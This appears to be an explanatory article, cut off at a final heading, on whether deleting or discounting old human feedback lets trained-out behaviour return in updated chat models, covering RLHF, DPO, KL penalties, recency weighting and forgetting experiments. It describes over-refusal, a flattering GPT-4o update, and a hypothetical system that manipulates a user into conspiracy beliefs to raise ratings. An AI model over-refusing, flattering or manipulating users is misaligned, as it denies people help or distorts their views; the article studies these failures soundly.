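# Whether dropping old human feedback from a continually updated model brings back trained-out behaviour

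## How released models are updated, and what it means to drop feedback

Companies usually keep updating a chat model after they release it. They retrain it using users' ratings and faults found by staff, then release the new version, often under the same name. In a May 2025 post on how it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI reported five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, each with new post-training (the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus). Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described a faster cycle in which it uses people's reactions to train a new version of its coding model every five hours.

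Much of this training reduces unwanted behaviour. A language model trained only on a text corpus may help with a robbery or agree with whatever the user believes. Human feedback, meaning people's ratings, comparisons or corrections of model outputs that serve as a training signal, can make such answers rare. A trained-out behaviour is one that earlier training has made rare. Developers may later delete the feedback, leave it out of the next training run, give it less weight or outweigh it with newer signals, and it is not obvious whether the behaviour stays rare once they do. That depends largely on where the effect of the feedback is stored after training.

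### From a preference pair to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually starts from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the one a person preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected an early, large set of these pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The labels were noisy, with Anthropic's researchers agreeing with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

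*Preference Data*, by Lambert, describes the commercial version of this process, in which developers contract with data vendors who deliver pairs in weekly batches. Many products also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users. AI models now supply some of the labels, but the leading developers have not disclosed what share.

Suppose users sometimes tell a chat model that the maximum dose of a painkiller has not worked and ask how much more to take. An early release of the model answers by naming a larger dose. Labellers are shown pairs of replies, one that names a larger dose and one that keeps to the limit and sends the user to a pharmacist, and they choose the second. The developer ends up with 3,000 such pairs.

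A reward model turns the pairs into scores. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r, and training adjusts it until the differences between scores predict people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A lead of two points corresponds to an 88% chance that a person picks A. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the training loss for each pair as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss is large when the rejected response scores higher, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's lead grows. After this training, the reward model can stand in for the labellers, more or less reliably, on prompts they never saw.

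Researchers call the language model under training the policy, because it amounts to a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. If this goes on too long, the scores become unreliable. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy's responses similar scores early in training, but later the one not used to optimise the policy gave lower scores.

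The usual brake is a KL penalty, a term that penalises the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model:

total reward = r − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL term is the average, over responses that the policy itself generates, of the log of the policy's probability minus the log of the reference model's. The coefficient β sets how much the drift costs. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the policy that maximises this objective:

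π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a response, π_ref the reference model, and Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the result.

In the painkiller case, suppose the reference model names a larger dose 20% of the time, the reward model scores that reply two points below the safe one, and β is 0.5. The odds of the unsafe reply fall by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and its probability drops from 20% to just under 0.5%, but not to zero. If the reward model gave both replies the same score, the odds would be the same as in the reference model.

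Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The derivation turns the formula above round, so that the reward becomes β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from the score of the other. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

−log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )

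In DPO, training on each preference pair raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. DPO produces no separate reward model that could carry old feedback into later updates.

Some developers use little or no KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they didn't need the penalty, and Lambert notes that several 2026 recipes for tool-using models omit it.

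### Continued training and retraining from the base

All of this describes a single training run. Whether the next update preserves what the model learned from old feedback depends heavily on which checkpoint the training starts from.

Continued training starts from the weights of the previous released version, as in Cursor's five-hour cycle. The updated model therefore starts with the painkiller lesson already in its weights, and keeps it until later training overwrites it. Overwriting can happen by accident, because the same weights produce many different behaviours. For example, an update meant to give the model a warmer tone may change its answers about doses even though no new pair mentions medicine. This loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on new data is called catastrophic forgetting. The standard countermeasure is replay, mixing stored earlier examples, or substitutes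 for them, into the later training.

Retraining from the base repeats the alignment training from the pretrained model, so only the data and the reward signals carry over. Bai and colleagues worked this way. In each round they mixed new comparisons with the existing ones, trained new reward models on the mixture and then trained new policies. OpenAI says its post-training also starts with a pretrained base model, which then goes through supervised fine-tuning (imitation of good example responses) and reinforcement learning on several reward signals. If the 3,000 pairs and everything derived from them are missing, the new model is never trained on what they taught, so "forgetting" is the wrong word for any failure that results. The model might still behave well, either because related feedback generalises (pairs about mixing medicines with alcohol, say) or because a newer pretrained model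 is more careful, but the developer can't rely on this without checking.

The size of this difference can be calculated from the formula for the optimal policy. Suppose the next update's reward signal now scores the two painkiller replies equally. The probability of the unsafe reply stays at just under half a percent if the reference model is the previous release, but returns to 20% if the reference model has had no preference training. If the new signal instead favours the unsafe reply by one point, perhaps because users in pain like a definite number, the probability rises to about 3% with the previous release as the reference and 65% with the model that has had no preference training.

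Continued training looks much safer on these figures, but the protection wears off with repeated updates. If each release becomes the reference model for the next, a second update with the same one-point lean brings the unsafe reply back to 20%, and the effect of the original feedback is gone. The figures also favour continued training because they treat each prompt separately, which leaves out any damage that training on other subjects does through the shared weights.

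### Where old feedback survives, and how developers drop it

Old feedback can survive in four places: the stored data, a reward model trained on that data, the released model's weights, and the test suite the developer runs before a release. The 3,000 painkiller pairs are stored on a disk. Because of them, the reward model gives the unsafe reply a low score, and the released model tends to state the limit. Someone at the company may also have turned the original complaint into a test question. A test doesn't change the weights, but a failure can delay a release or prompt staff to collect new pairs.

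Deleting the pairs therefore does not change the model already in service. The deletion takes effect at the next training run that would have used them, and perhaps not even then, because a developer who retrains from the base model but keeps the old reward model will still pass on what the pairs taught. Reward models are useful only for a limited time, though. Bai and colleagues kept replacing theirs because they found them less reliable at the high scores that better policies reach, and a new reward model is shaped only by its own training data.

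Developers drop feedback when they remove it from training or reduce its influence, whether by deletion, expiry, down-weighting or dilution. Deletion can be routine quality control. According to Lambert, teams that buy preference data expect to discard a larger share of the earlier batches because of quality problems. If the painkiller pairs came from a vendor's careless first week of work, the team may delete them with the rest of the batch.

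Feedback expiry is a rule that removes feedback from use after a set time or event. A developer might discard all feedback after twelve months, whatever its subject. For the model that suggests code edits in Cursor's editor, the event is a model update. Cursor explained that its training method works only on samples from the policy it is optimising, so each update makes the earlier samples unusable. The company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect new samples. Under that design, old feedback affects the model mainly through the changes it has already made to the weights.

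An age limit on feedback can remove far more data on one subject than on another. Anthropic's 2022 data came in three tranches. The first held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, the second 52,000 and 2,000, and the third 22,000 and none. Discarding the first tranche would have removed 37% of the helpfulness data and 95% of the red-teaming data. Bai and colleagues also report that reward models trained mainly for either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because the most helpful reply to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. They kept all three tranches for their final models, so they did not test the effect of an age limit, but a reward model trained on the remaining data would probably have been poor at identifying harmful replies.

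Down-weighting keeps the old pairs but multiplies their contribution to the loss by a number below one. Recency weighting is a form of down-weighting in which newer feedback counts for more than older feedback. In dilution, the developer leaves the old data unchanged but adds so much new data that the old data has less influence. If the training set has 100,000 pairs, the 3,000 painkiller pairs make up 3% of it, and after the developer adds 900,000 new pairs, they make up 0.3%.

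Adding many new pairs may do little harm by itself. As long as none of them contradicts the old pairs, the scores that best fit the whole set still rank the cautious reply higher, although a short training run might not learn such a rare preference well. New pairs that contradict the old ones can reverse the ranking. If 9,000 new pairs favour the definite number and 3,000 old pairs favour the cautious reply, the cautious reply wins only a quarter of the relevant comparisons. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then log(1/3), or about −1.1, so the reward model scores the definite number higher. If the developer also weights the old pairs at a tenth, 300 contradicting pairs are enough for a tie.

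Dilution can happen between reward signals as well as inside a dataset. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quoted OpenAI's explanation of a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said the changes, which included a new signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". In that explanation, OpenAI did not describe deleting any feedback or say how old any of it was.

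### Telling a return from other changes

Showing that an update has brought back an old behaviour requires running the same test before the old feedback took effect, after it took effect, and after the later update. The rate of unsafe painkiller replies, for example, would have to start high, fall, and rise again. If the updated model instead tells people to take a double dose of a herbal sedative, which no earlier version did, that is a new fault, and keeping the painkiller pairs might not have prevented it. The change may also be an intended change of policy, such as a decision by the developer to let verified nurses ask about hospital doses above the limit on the box. Users generally see only the answers given after the later update, which can look alike in all these cases.

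Even if the unsafe behaviour really does return, dropping the old feedback may not be the cause, since the update might have brought the behaviour back even with that feedback included. To test this decisively, researchers would give two copies of the same model the same update, with the same new data, settings and number of training steps. One run would include the 3,000 painkiller pairs, and the other would replace them with 3,000 pairs on a neutral subject to keep the amount of training equal. If unsafe replies rose only in the second run, and did so again when the researchers repeated both runs with different random seeds, dropping the old feedback would be the cause.

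That design tests whether the feedback's presence matters. Testing whether its age also matters takes a third copy, trained with 3,000 newly collected pairs on the same prompts with the same verdicts. There is some reason to expect fresh pairs to work better. Lambert explains that preference data are most useful when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative (loosely, on-policy data), and a two-year-old pair may compare replies that the current model would hardly ever write. If the fresh pairs protected the model no better than the old ones, only the content of the feedback would matter, and a developer could drop old pairs as long as someone collected the same feedback again.

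Bai and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the first tranche and another on the same number drawn evenly from all three tranches, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second, so replacing two thirds of the oldest data with newer data improved the model, at least by this measure. But both policies were trained and judged only on helpfulness. The experiment is therefore good evidence for collecting fresh feedback, but it did not test whether harmful behaviour returns when the old feedback is dropped.

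Researchers mostly rely on two rates for this. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that it refuses. In the painkiller case, the harmful requests ask for a dose above the limit, and the harmless ones ask what the limit is. A model that refuses every question about medicine has a perfect attack success rate of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100%. Bai and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their earlier models, which recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They partly fixed it by training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts.

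The attack success rate and the over-refusal rate can each mislead when read alone. Suppose an update raises attack success from 2% to 6%. If over-refusal fell from 30% to 5% at the same time, the developer may have made the trade on purpose. If over-refusal stayed at 30%, the model lost some protection with no benefit to users. An update can also hold attack success at 2% by refusing more of everything. The unchanged rate then doesn't show that the model has lost what the old pairs taught it, which was how to tell a dangerous question about painkillers from an ordinary one.

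## What theory says about discounting and deleting old feedback

Labellers change their minds, and so do the experts and regulators they rely on. A developer that pools several years of preference pairs and weights them equally will therefore train on some verdicts that people would now reverse. Ordinary DPO treats these contradictions as noise in the labels. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) introduces Non-Stationary DPO, which assumes that preferences change over time and gives each pair less weight as it ages.

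### The case for discounting

Non-Stationary DPO uses the same model of choice as an ordinary reward model, except that the score now depends on a date t:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

The developer has pairs from periods 1 to T − 1 and wants the scores that apply in the current period, T. The training loss is the DPO loss with the term for each pair from period t multiplied by γ^(T−t−1), where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Pairs from the latest period have a weight of 1, those from the period before have a weight of γ, and so on. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

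Son and colleagues proved a bound on the method's regret, which is how much less reward the trained policy earns than the best available policy, judged by present preferences. The proof covers a simplified policy that scores responses with a weighted sum of d fixed features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4), where B caps the total drift in the best weights and n is the number of pairs. Halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences never change. The analysis also gives a discount factor, γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), which equals 1 when there is no drift.

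The bound is not much help with rare hazards. Its coverage assumptions require that every period contributes some minimum number of pairs and that the reference model's responses vary along every feature, but they don't require every period to have pairs about every hazard. The bound also loosens as the least-explored feature gets rarer. Regret is an average over all prompts, so if rewards run from 0 to 1 and one prompt in 10,000 concerns the hazard, a policy that answers all of those prompts as badly as possible adds at most 0.0001 to its regret.

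Experiments by Son and colleagues support discounting old feedback when preferences drift. In a small simulation, they generated 20 preference pairs in each of 100 periods. Preferences stayed fixed for 33 periods, rotated over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. Ordinary DPO was the least accurate at predicting preferences in period 101, while Non-Stationary DPO stayed above 80% accuracy for any discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.97 (the formula gives about 0.94 here). They also tested deletion, using a sliding window that ignored pairs beyond a set age. A well-chosen window ended up about as accurate as Non-Stationary DPO but took more training steps. Windows long enough to include the older, conflicting pairs were less accurate.

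They then trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, on datasets with artificial drift. When survey opinions shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians, the discounted method predicted current opinions with over 60% accuracy, against about 55% for undiscounted methods. In other tests, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's to another's, and the accuracy gap reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. On data with no drift, discounting did no measurable harm.

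None of these tests includes old feedback that is still correct but covers something missing from recent data. In the tests with reward-model labels, Son and colleagues assigned the pairs to periods at random, so every subject still appeared in the recent periods. One of those tests used Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, with early labels that rewarded helpfulness and later ones that rewarded safety. Discounting the old pairs therefore favoured safety, whereas the concern about trained-out behaviour is that the old labels are the ones that reward safety.

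The method also assumes, as Son and colleagues state, that present preferences matter most. That seems reasonable for opinions about global issues, but less obviously right for painkiller doses, where a lack of recent complaints may only mean that the earlier training worked.

### A rare hazard under a discount and under a window

Suppose a developer sets the discount factor γ at 0.95 a week and receives 10,000 pairs every week. Eventually the total weight of all the pairs approaches 10,000 / (1 − 0.95) = 200,000. If 1,000 of one week's pairs then concern a rare hazard, such as painkiller overdoses, they start with 0.5% of the total weight. Fifty-two weeks later, each has 0.95^52, or about 7%, of its original weight, and together they have about 0.035% of the total.

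Dilution would have caused part of this decline even without the discount. If the developer weighted all feedback equally, those thousand pairs would make up about 0.2% of a year's data. The discount cuts that share by a factor of five or six.

A 26-week window keeps the same pairs at full weight for half a year, so it preserves more of the lesson than the discount does during that time. It then removes the pairs entirely and preserves none of the lesson, whereas the discount would still give them 26% of their original weight at that point.

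Neither rule depends on what the pairs are about. A developer who picks γ to keep up with slang or opinions on the news also applies it to pairs about a dose limit that hasn't changed in years.

### When a small weight is enough

The effect of a lesson having 0.035% of the weight depends on how the model learns. A tabular model stores a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt, so training on one subject can't affect another. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analysed DPO in such a model, with no response appearing in more than one pair. They proved that, for any β, the loss keeps falling as the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one grow towards infinity. A larger β can slow this growth but can't change its limit.

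The argument carries over to discounted pairs. Write s for the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A pair with weight w contributes −w · log σ(s) to the loss, and the slope of that term is −w · σ(−s). For any w above zero the slope is negative everywhere, so training on an unopposed pair keeps widening the gap. In this idealised model, a pair at 7% weight eventually widens the gap as much as a pair at full weight does. Deleting the pair sets w to zero, which makes the slope zero and leaves the gap where it started.

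Real training limits how far the model moves, and these limits make the weight matter. Suppose the loss also includes a penalty of 0.05 · s² for departing from the reference model, which is roughly how a KL penalty behaves for small changes. The gap s that minimises the loss then satisfies w · σ(−s) = 0.1 · s. With β = 1 and two replies that start out equally likely, full weight gives a gap of 1.63, so the model picks the cautious reply over the other 84% of the time. At 7% weight, the gap is 0.30 and the model picks the cautious reply 57% of the time, not far above the 50% that deletion would leave.

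Stopping training early has a similar effect, because under plain gradient descent a pair with 7% weight needs about 14 times as many steps to open the same gap as one at full weight. Pairs also affect each other through shared parameters. If the model hasn't yet learned to tell dangerous dose questions from ordinary ones, the pairs that reward caution work against all the pairs that reward a direct answer, and the relative weights determine which kind of response the model learns.

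Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on real networks, though not on chat models. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the classifiers early in training, but the effect had almost disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of it. Removing examples from a class, instead of down-weighting them, did change the final predictions.

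*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) attributes the pattern to the size of the network's parameters. Early stopping and strong regularisation both keep the parameters from growing without limit, so the network never reaches the solution at which importance weights stop mattering. A later re-test, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that importance weights have an effect early in training, but L2 regularisation restored that effect in only some of the settings it tested.

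The early phase is probably the relevant one for preference training, which is usually short. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas people normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. A developer therefore shouldn't count on the tabular result. Old pairs kept at a low weight still contain the lesson, but the model may barely learn it in a short run.

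### Why fresh feedback may not replace the old

Relying on new feedback to teach the lesson again is difficult because successful training makes the relevant mistakes rare. Suppose an unwanted behaviour falls from 5% of responses to 0.1%. A sample of 10,000 responses would then contain about 10 examples for people to correct, down from about 500.

Preference pairs also provide less training signal against a behaviour as it becomes rarer. A pair teaches the model to avoid the behaviour only if one response shows it and the other doesn't. If the developer samples both responses from the current model, about 950 of every 10,000 pairs have that contrast at a 5% failure rate, and about 20 do at 0.1%. Useful pairs are even scarcer for rare subjects. With 10,000 pairs a week and one prompt in 10,000 on the hazard, a 26-week window holds about 26 pairs on it. At a 0.1% failure rate, only about 0.05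 of those pairs would be expected to have the contrast.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a cycle of this kind in game-playing agents. In one of its toy games, a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but dies if it steps off the top. A standard deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action, quickly learned to stay back from the edge. As training continued, it saw fewer falls. Eventually it began always moving towards the top, and fell again.

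They explain that once the old falls have left the replay buffer (the store of past experience the agent trains on), nothing in the training discourages the agent from returning to the edge. Keeping all past experience and sampling it uniformly only delays this, because the falls' share of the data shrinks towards zero. A tabular agent doesn't have this problem, because it never forgets what it learned about states it no longer visits.

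In tests by Lipton and colleagues, sampling the catastrophes more often did not improve on the standard agent. A separate "fear model", a network trained to predict imminent catastrophe, worked better. They drew half of its training examples from a permanent store of dangerous states and subtracted its output from the agent's learning target. On the hill, every agent with a fear model eventually stopped falling. In the Atari game Seaquest, though, such agents scored higher but died about as often as before. The closest counterpart for a chat model would be a permanent reward model for known hazards, trained on feedback that never expires. The agents were small and learned from their own accidents, so the study supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it operates in chat models.

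A fairly good reply to the scarcity argument is that people can go looking for mistakes. Red-teamers can write prompts that provoke the old behaviour, and a developer can use an earlier model's output as the bad response. But someone has to know which behaviours to look for, and a developer who has deleted the old pairs may have deleted the best record of them. Relying mainly on recent batches of pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3, keeps the data close to what the current model would write, so the data contains few examples of what the model has stopped doing.

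### What a KL penalty on new prompts leaves free

A KL penalty towards the previous release looks like a substitute for old feedback, since that release already behaves well. Whether it works depends on which prompts the developer computes it on. Written out in full, the training objective is an average over the prompts in the new training set:

average over new prompts x of [ expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

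If the new prompts don't include a painkiller question, the policy's answer to that question doesn't enter this average. Two policies that agree on every new prompt therefore score the same, even if one of them always answers the painkiller question with a larger dose. The earlier calculation, in which a penalty towards the previous release held the unsafe reply at just under half a percent, assumed that the penalty covered the painkiller prompt.

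Leaving unused prompts out of the KL penalty is harmless in a tabular model, because training changes only the probabilities for the prompts it uses. It may be harmful in a neural network, because prompts share weights. Suppose the update for a warmer tone raises the probability of a phrasing from 50% to 62% on everyday prompts, a KL divergence of about 0.03. If the same update also raises the log-odds of the unsafe painkiller reply by 2, the rate of unsafe replies rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%, but the penalty includes only the 0.03 from the everyday prompts.

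Measuring KL on the old prompts gives a loose guarantee. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average score on a set of test prompts, with scores between 0 and 1, can change by at most the average of √(2 · KL) on those same prompts. To guarantee with this bound that unsafe replies rise by no more than one percentage point, the average KL on the hazard prompts would have to stay below 0.00005.

Drift on new prompts and damage to old abilities often occur together. Lambert reports a correlation with an R² of 0.96 between forgetting and KL measured on new-task data, which *RL's Razor* (2025) found for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning generally reduced alignment drift in two small models. The penalty is therefore worth using, but a correlation across broad tests can hold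 even when a behaviour that started in one response in a thousand becomes seven times as common.

A more direct remedy is to store the old prompts and compute the penalty on them too. This doesn't need the old labels, because the previous release supplies the target behaviour. A developer who has to delete people's labels could therefore still protect the behaviour learned from them, as long as the developer can keep the prompts.

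### When the old verdict is out of date

Even if deletion and discounting are both risky, keeping all feedback forever fails when a preference truly reverses. Suppose 3,000 old pairs favour a reply that gives the maximum dose as eight tablets a day. A regulator then lowers the limit to six, and labellers produce 500 new pairs that favour the new figure.

With equal weights, the new reply wins one comparison in seven, so its score is about 1.8 points behind. If β is 0.5 and the reference model assigns the two replies equal probability, the trained model gives the correct limit less than 3% of the time, because feedback that once made it safe now trains it to give a dangerous answer.

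Discounting helps, but slowly. At γ = 0.95 a week, the 3,000 superseded pairs have to be about 35 weeks old before 500 new ones balance them. After a year, their combined weight is about 208, and the model gives the correct limit about 85% of the time. Removing or relabelling the superseded pairs fixes the problem at the next training run without weakening anything else the model learned from old feedback. The example favours expiring feedback by event and subject rather than by age, at least where someone can identify the event.

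Changes in taste are harder to handle than changes in dose limits, because no regulator announces them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve when the system can itself influence them, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob, who rates this −100 at first but +100 once he has become a believer. If the system maximises the ratings Bob gives at each moment and plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

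Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids that if he starts out a sceptic. If he starts out a believer, the best policy is to keep him one, even if he would later have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They compared eight objectives, including ones based on a person's final preferences or on one set of preferences that the designer picks as correct. Each either risked rewarding unwanted influence or was so cautious that in many settings it ruled out any action.

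Recency weighting and permanent retention can both give weight to the wrong ratings. If users come to enjoy flattery because a model has been flattering them, their latest ratings will favour it, and discounting will reduce the influence of older ratings that penalised it. Permanent retention protects those older ratings, but it also preserves every outdated view the early labellers held. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining on fresh ratings doesn't necessarily break the lock-in either, because people who have been influenced may ask for more of the same. A rating's age is therefore not enough to decide whether it should count. A developer has to judge which changes of preference to respect, and for matters like tone there may be no outside fact to check that judgement against.

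### Proving that an update stays safe

Once a developer has decided which old behaviour should stay, at least one method can provide a formal guarantee without keeping the old feedback in training. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region around the current model's weights in which every setting meets a chosen standard on the old task. If an update moves the weights outside the region, the developer moves them to the nearest point inside it. The guarantee then holds regardless of the new data or the training method. For several old tasks, the weights have to stay where all the regions overlap.

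The guarantee concerns an average over one distribution of old examples. It assumes that the held-out test examples are independent draws from that distribution and that the measure of failure has fixed upper and lower limits. It also includes a margin that depends on the sample size. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so a worst-case failure rate of 2% on the sample guarantees only that the rate over the whole distribution is at most about 5.9%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 0.1% with the same inequality would take about 1.5 million examples, even if none of them failed. A bound designed for rare events could reduce that to about 3,000, but they would all have to be examples of the specific hazard.

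Nobody has yet shown that this works for a whole chat model. In their language tests, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze existing models and trained a single linear layer on their text representations to detect hate speech or classify sentiment, and they certified only that layer. The updated classifiers kept a useful level of guaranteed accuracy on the original task and sometimes matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the new one. The method bounds the network's output by passing ranges of possible weights through it layer by layer, and those bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider. In a deep network, the early layers may have almost no freedom to change.

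A developer could compute the region, then delete the old examples and keep the guarantee. But the region surrounds one particular set of weights, so the guarantee covers only training that continues from those weights. Retraining from the base model produces different weights, and certifying those would require the old examples again.

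## Experiments that train on new preferences after old ones

The most direct way to find out whether old preferences survive an update is to train a model on one set of preference pairs, then on another, and test it on the first set again. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, using DPO at both stages. The second stage started from the first stage's final weights and used none of its preference pairs. They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adjusts a small set of added ones, here about 1% of the model's parameter count.

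### Eight runs on four datasets

Bhandari and colleagues took two objectives from each of four public datasets and trained on them in both orders. They used harmlessness and helpfulness from HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues, 2022), with up to 9,000 comparison pairs each, and the same two objectives from PKU-SafeRLHF. Many of the PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness pairs compare a refusal-style answer with a plainly unsafe one, which makes the preference much easier to learn. The other objectives were verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, with about 2,000 pairs each, and instruction-following and honesty from UltraFeedback, with 7,000 each.

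After every stage, they scored each held-out pair for both objectives by its margin, the quantity inside the DPO loss. The margin is β times the log of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one.

During training, the DPO reference was the model at the start of each stage, but evaluation margins were always measured against the original Llama model. Otherwise the old objective's margin would have restarted from zero at the second stage, and the two stages could not have been compared. Accuracy was the share of pairs with a margin above zero, counting ties as half, so the original model scores 50% because all its margins are zero.

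On HH-RLHF, the second stage of training weakened the preference learned in the first, whichever preference came first. Helpfulness training cut the harmlessness margin from 0.925 to 0.707 and the accuracy from 67.0% to 61.4%. Harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin from 0.731 to 0.228 and the accuracy from 66.1% to 55.4%. With β at 0.3, the harmlessness margins mean that the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one fell from about 22 times the original model's to about 11 times, on a geometric average. For helpfulness, they fell from about 11 times to about 2. The second stage undid a third of the accuracy gain over 50% on harmlessness and two thirds of it on helpfulness.

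PKU-SafeRLHF gave a different result. After helpfulness training, the harmlessness margin rose from 14.07 to 16.93, and the accuracy stayed at about 96%.

Bhandari and colleagues attribute this partly to the strength of the original training signal, but their figures also fit a simpler account. They trained in both orders, so they measured how training on each objective alone affects accuracy on the other. The table compares that effect with what happened to the older objective when the model trained on it first and the newer one second. All figures are accuracies on the older objective.

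| Older objective, then newer objective | After the newer one alone | After the older one alone | After the older, then the newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 41.1% | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 38.1% | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 45.3% | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 51.2% | 66.0% | 57.0% |
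| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 73.5% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 51.4% | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, then honesty | 85.8% | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instruction-following | 84.3% | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The older preference held or improved in the three runs where the newer pairs alone would have taught it. It fell by 6 to 11 points in the other five. In two of those five, the newer pairs were almost neutral towards the older preference, leaving it at about 51% when used alone. It still fell by 9 or 10 points in those two runs, so new feedback can weaken an older preference without opposing it.

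Eight runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a check that takes little compute. Before an update, a developer could train a copy of an early model on the new pairs alone and test whether it learns the behaviours that the old pairs taught. If it doesn't, the developer has a reason to keep the old pairs.

The check would have distinguished between the two safety datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answers in the helpfulness pairs were mostly benign, so training on them also favoured harmless answers. In HH-RLHF, helpfulness training alone pushed harmlessness below the original model's level. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets in HH-RLHF contained no pair with reversed labels and shared less than 1% of their prompts, so the drop in harmlessness must have come from how the model generalised.

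### Which preferences moved

In the PKU-SafeRLHF run that trained on helpfulness first, harmlessness training raised the average helpfulness margin from 0.622 to 1.230, but accuracy fell by 10 points. Both can happen if the margin rises a lot on some pairs and falls below zero on a larger number. A developer who tracked only the average margin would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in accuracy.

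Bhandari and colleagues tracked each held-out pair separately, measuring the policy's average log-probability per token for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. On HH-RLHF, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs moved towards the chosen response during harmlessness training. When the order was reversed, 47.5% of the harmlessness pairs did so during helpfulness training. The small average loss on harmlessness therefore reflected many gains offset by slightly more losses.

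They then sorted the pairs by how strongly the model favoured the chosen response after the first stage. The helpfulness pairs in the top quarter lost the most, 0.093 on average, and those in the bottom quarter lost nothing. On harmlessness, the bottom half lost about 0.025 and the top quarter only 0.009. In both UltraFeedback runs, the top quarter gained far more than the rest. A strong preference did not by itself prevent losses, so a developer who tests only borderline cases, assuming the clear ones will hold, could miss some of them.

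The verbosity result on HelpSteer2 also depends on the measure. Coherence training lowered the average verbosity margin, but 60.9% of the verbosity pairs improved on the per-token measure. Verbosity pairs often compare a longer response with a shorter one, so dividing by length probably explains some of the difference.

### Why the gradients looked unrelated

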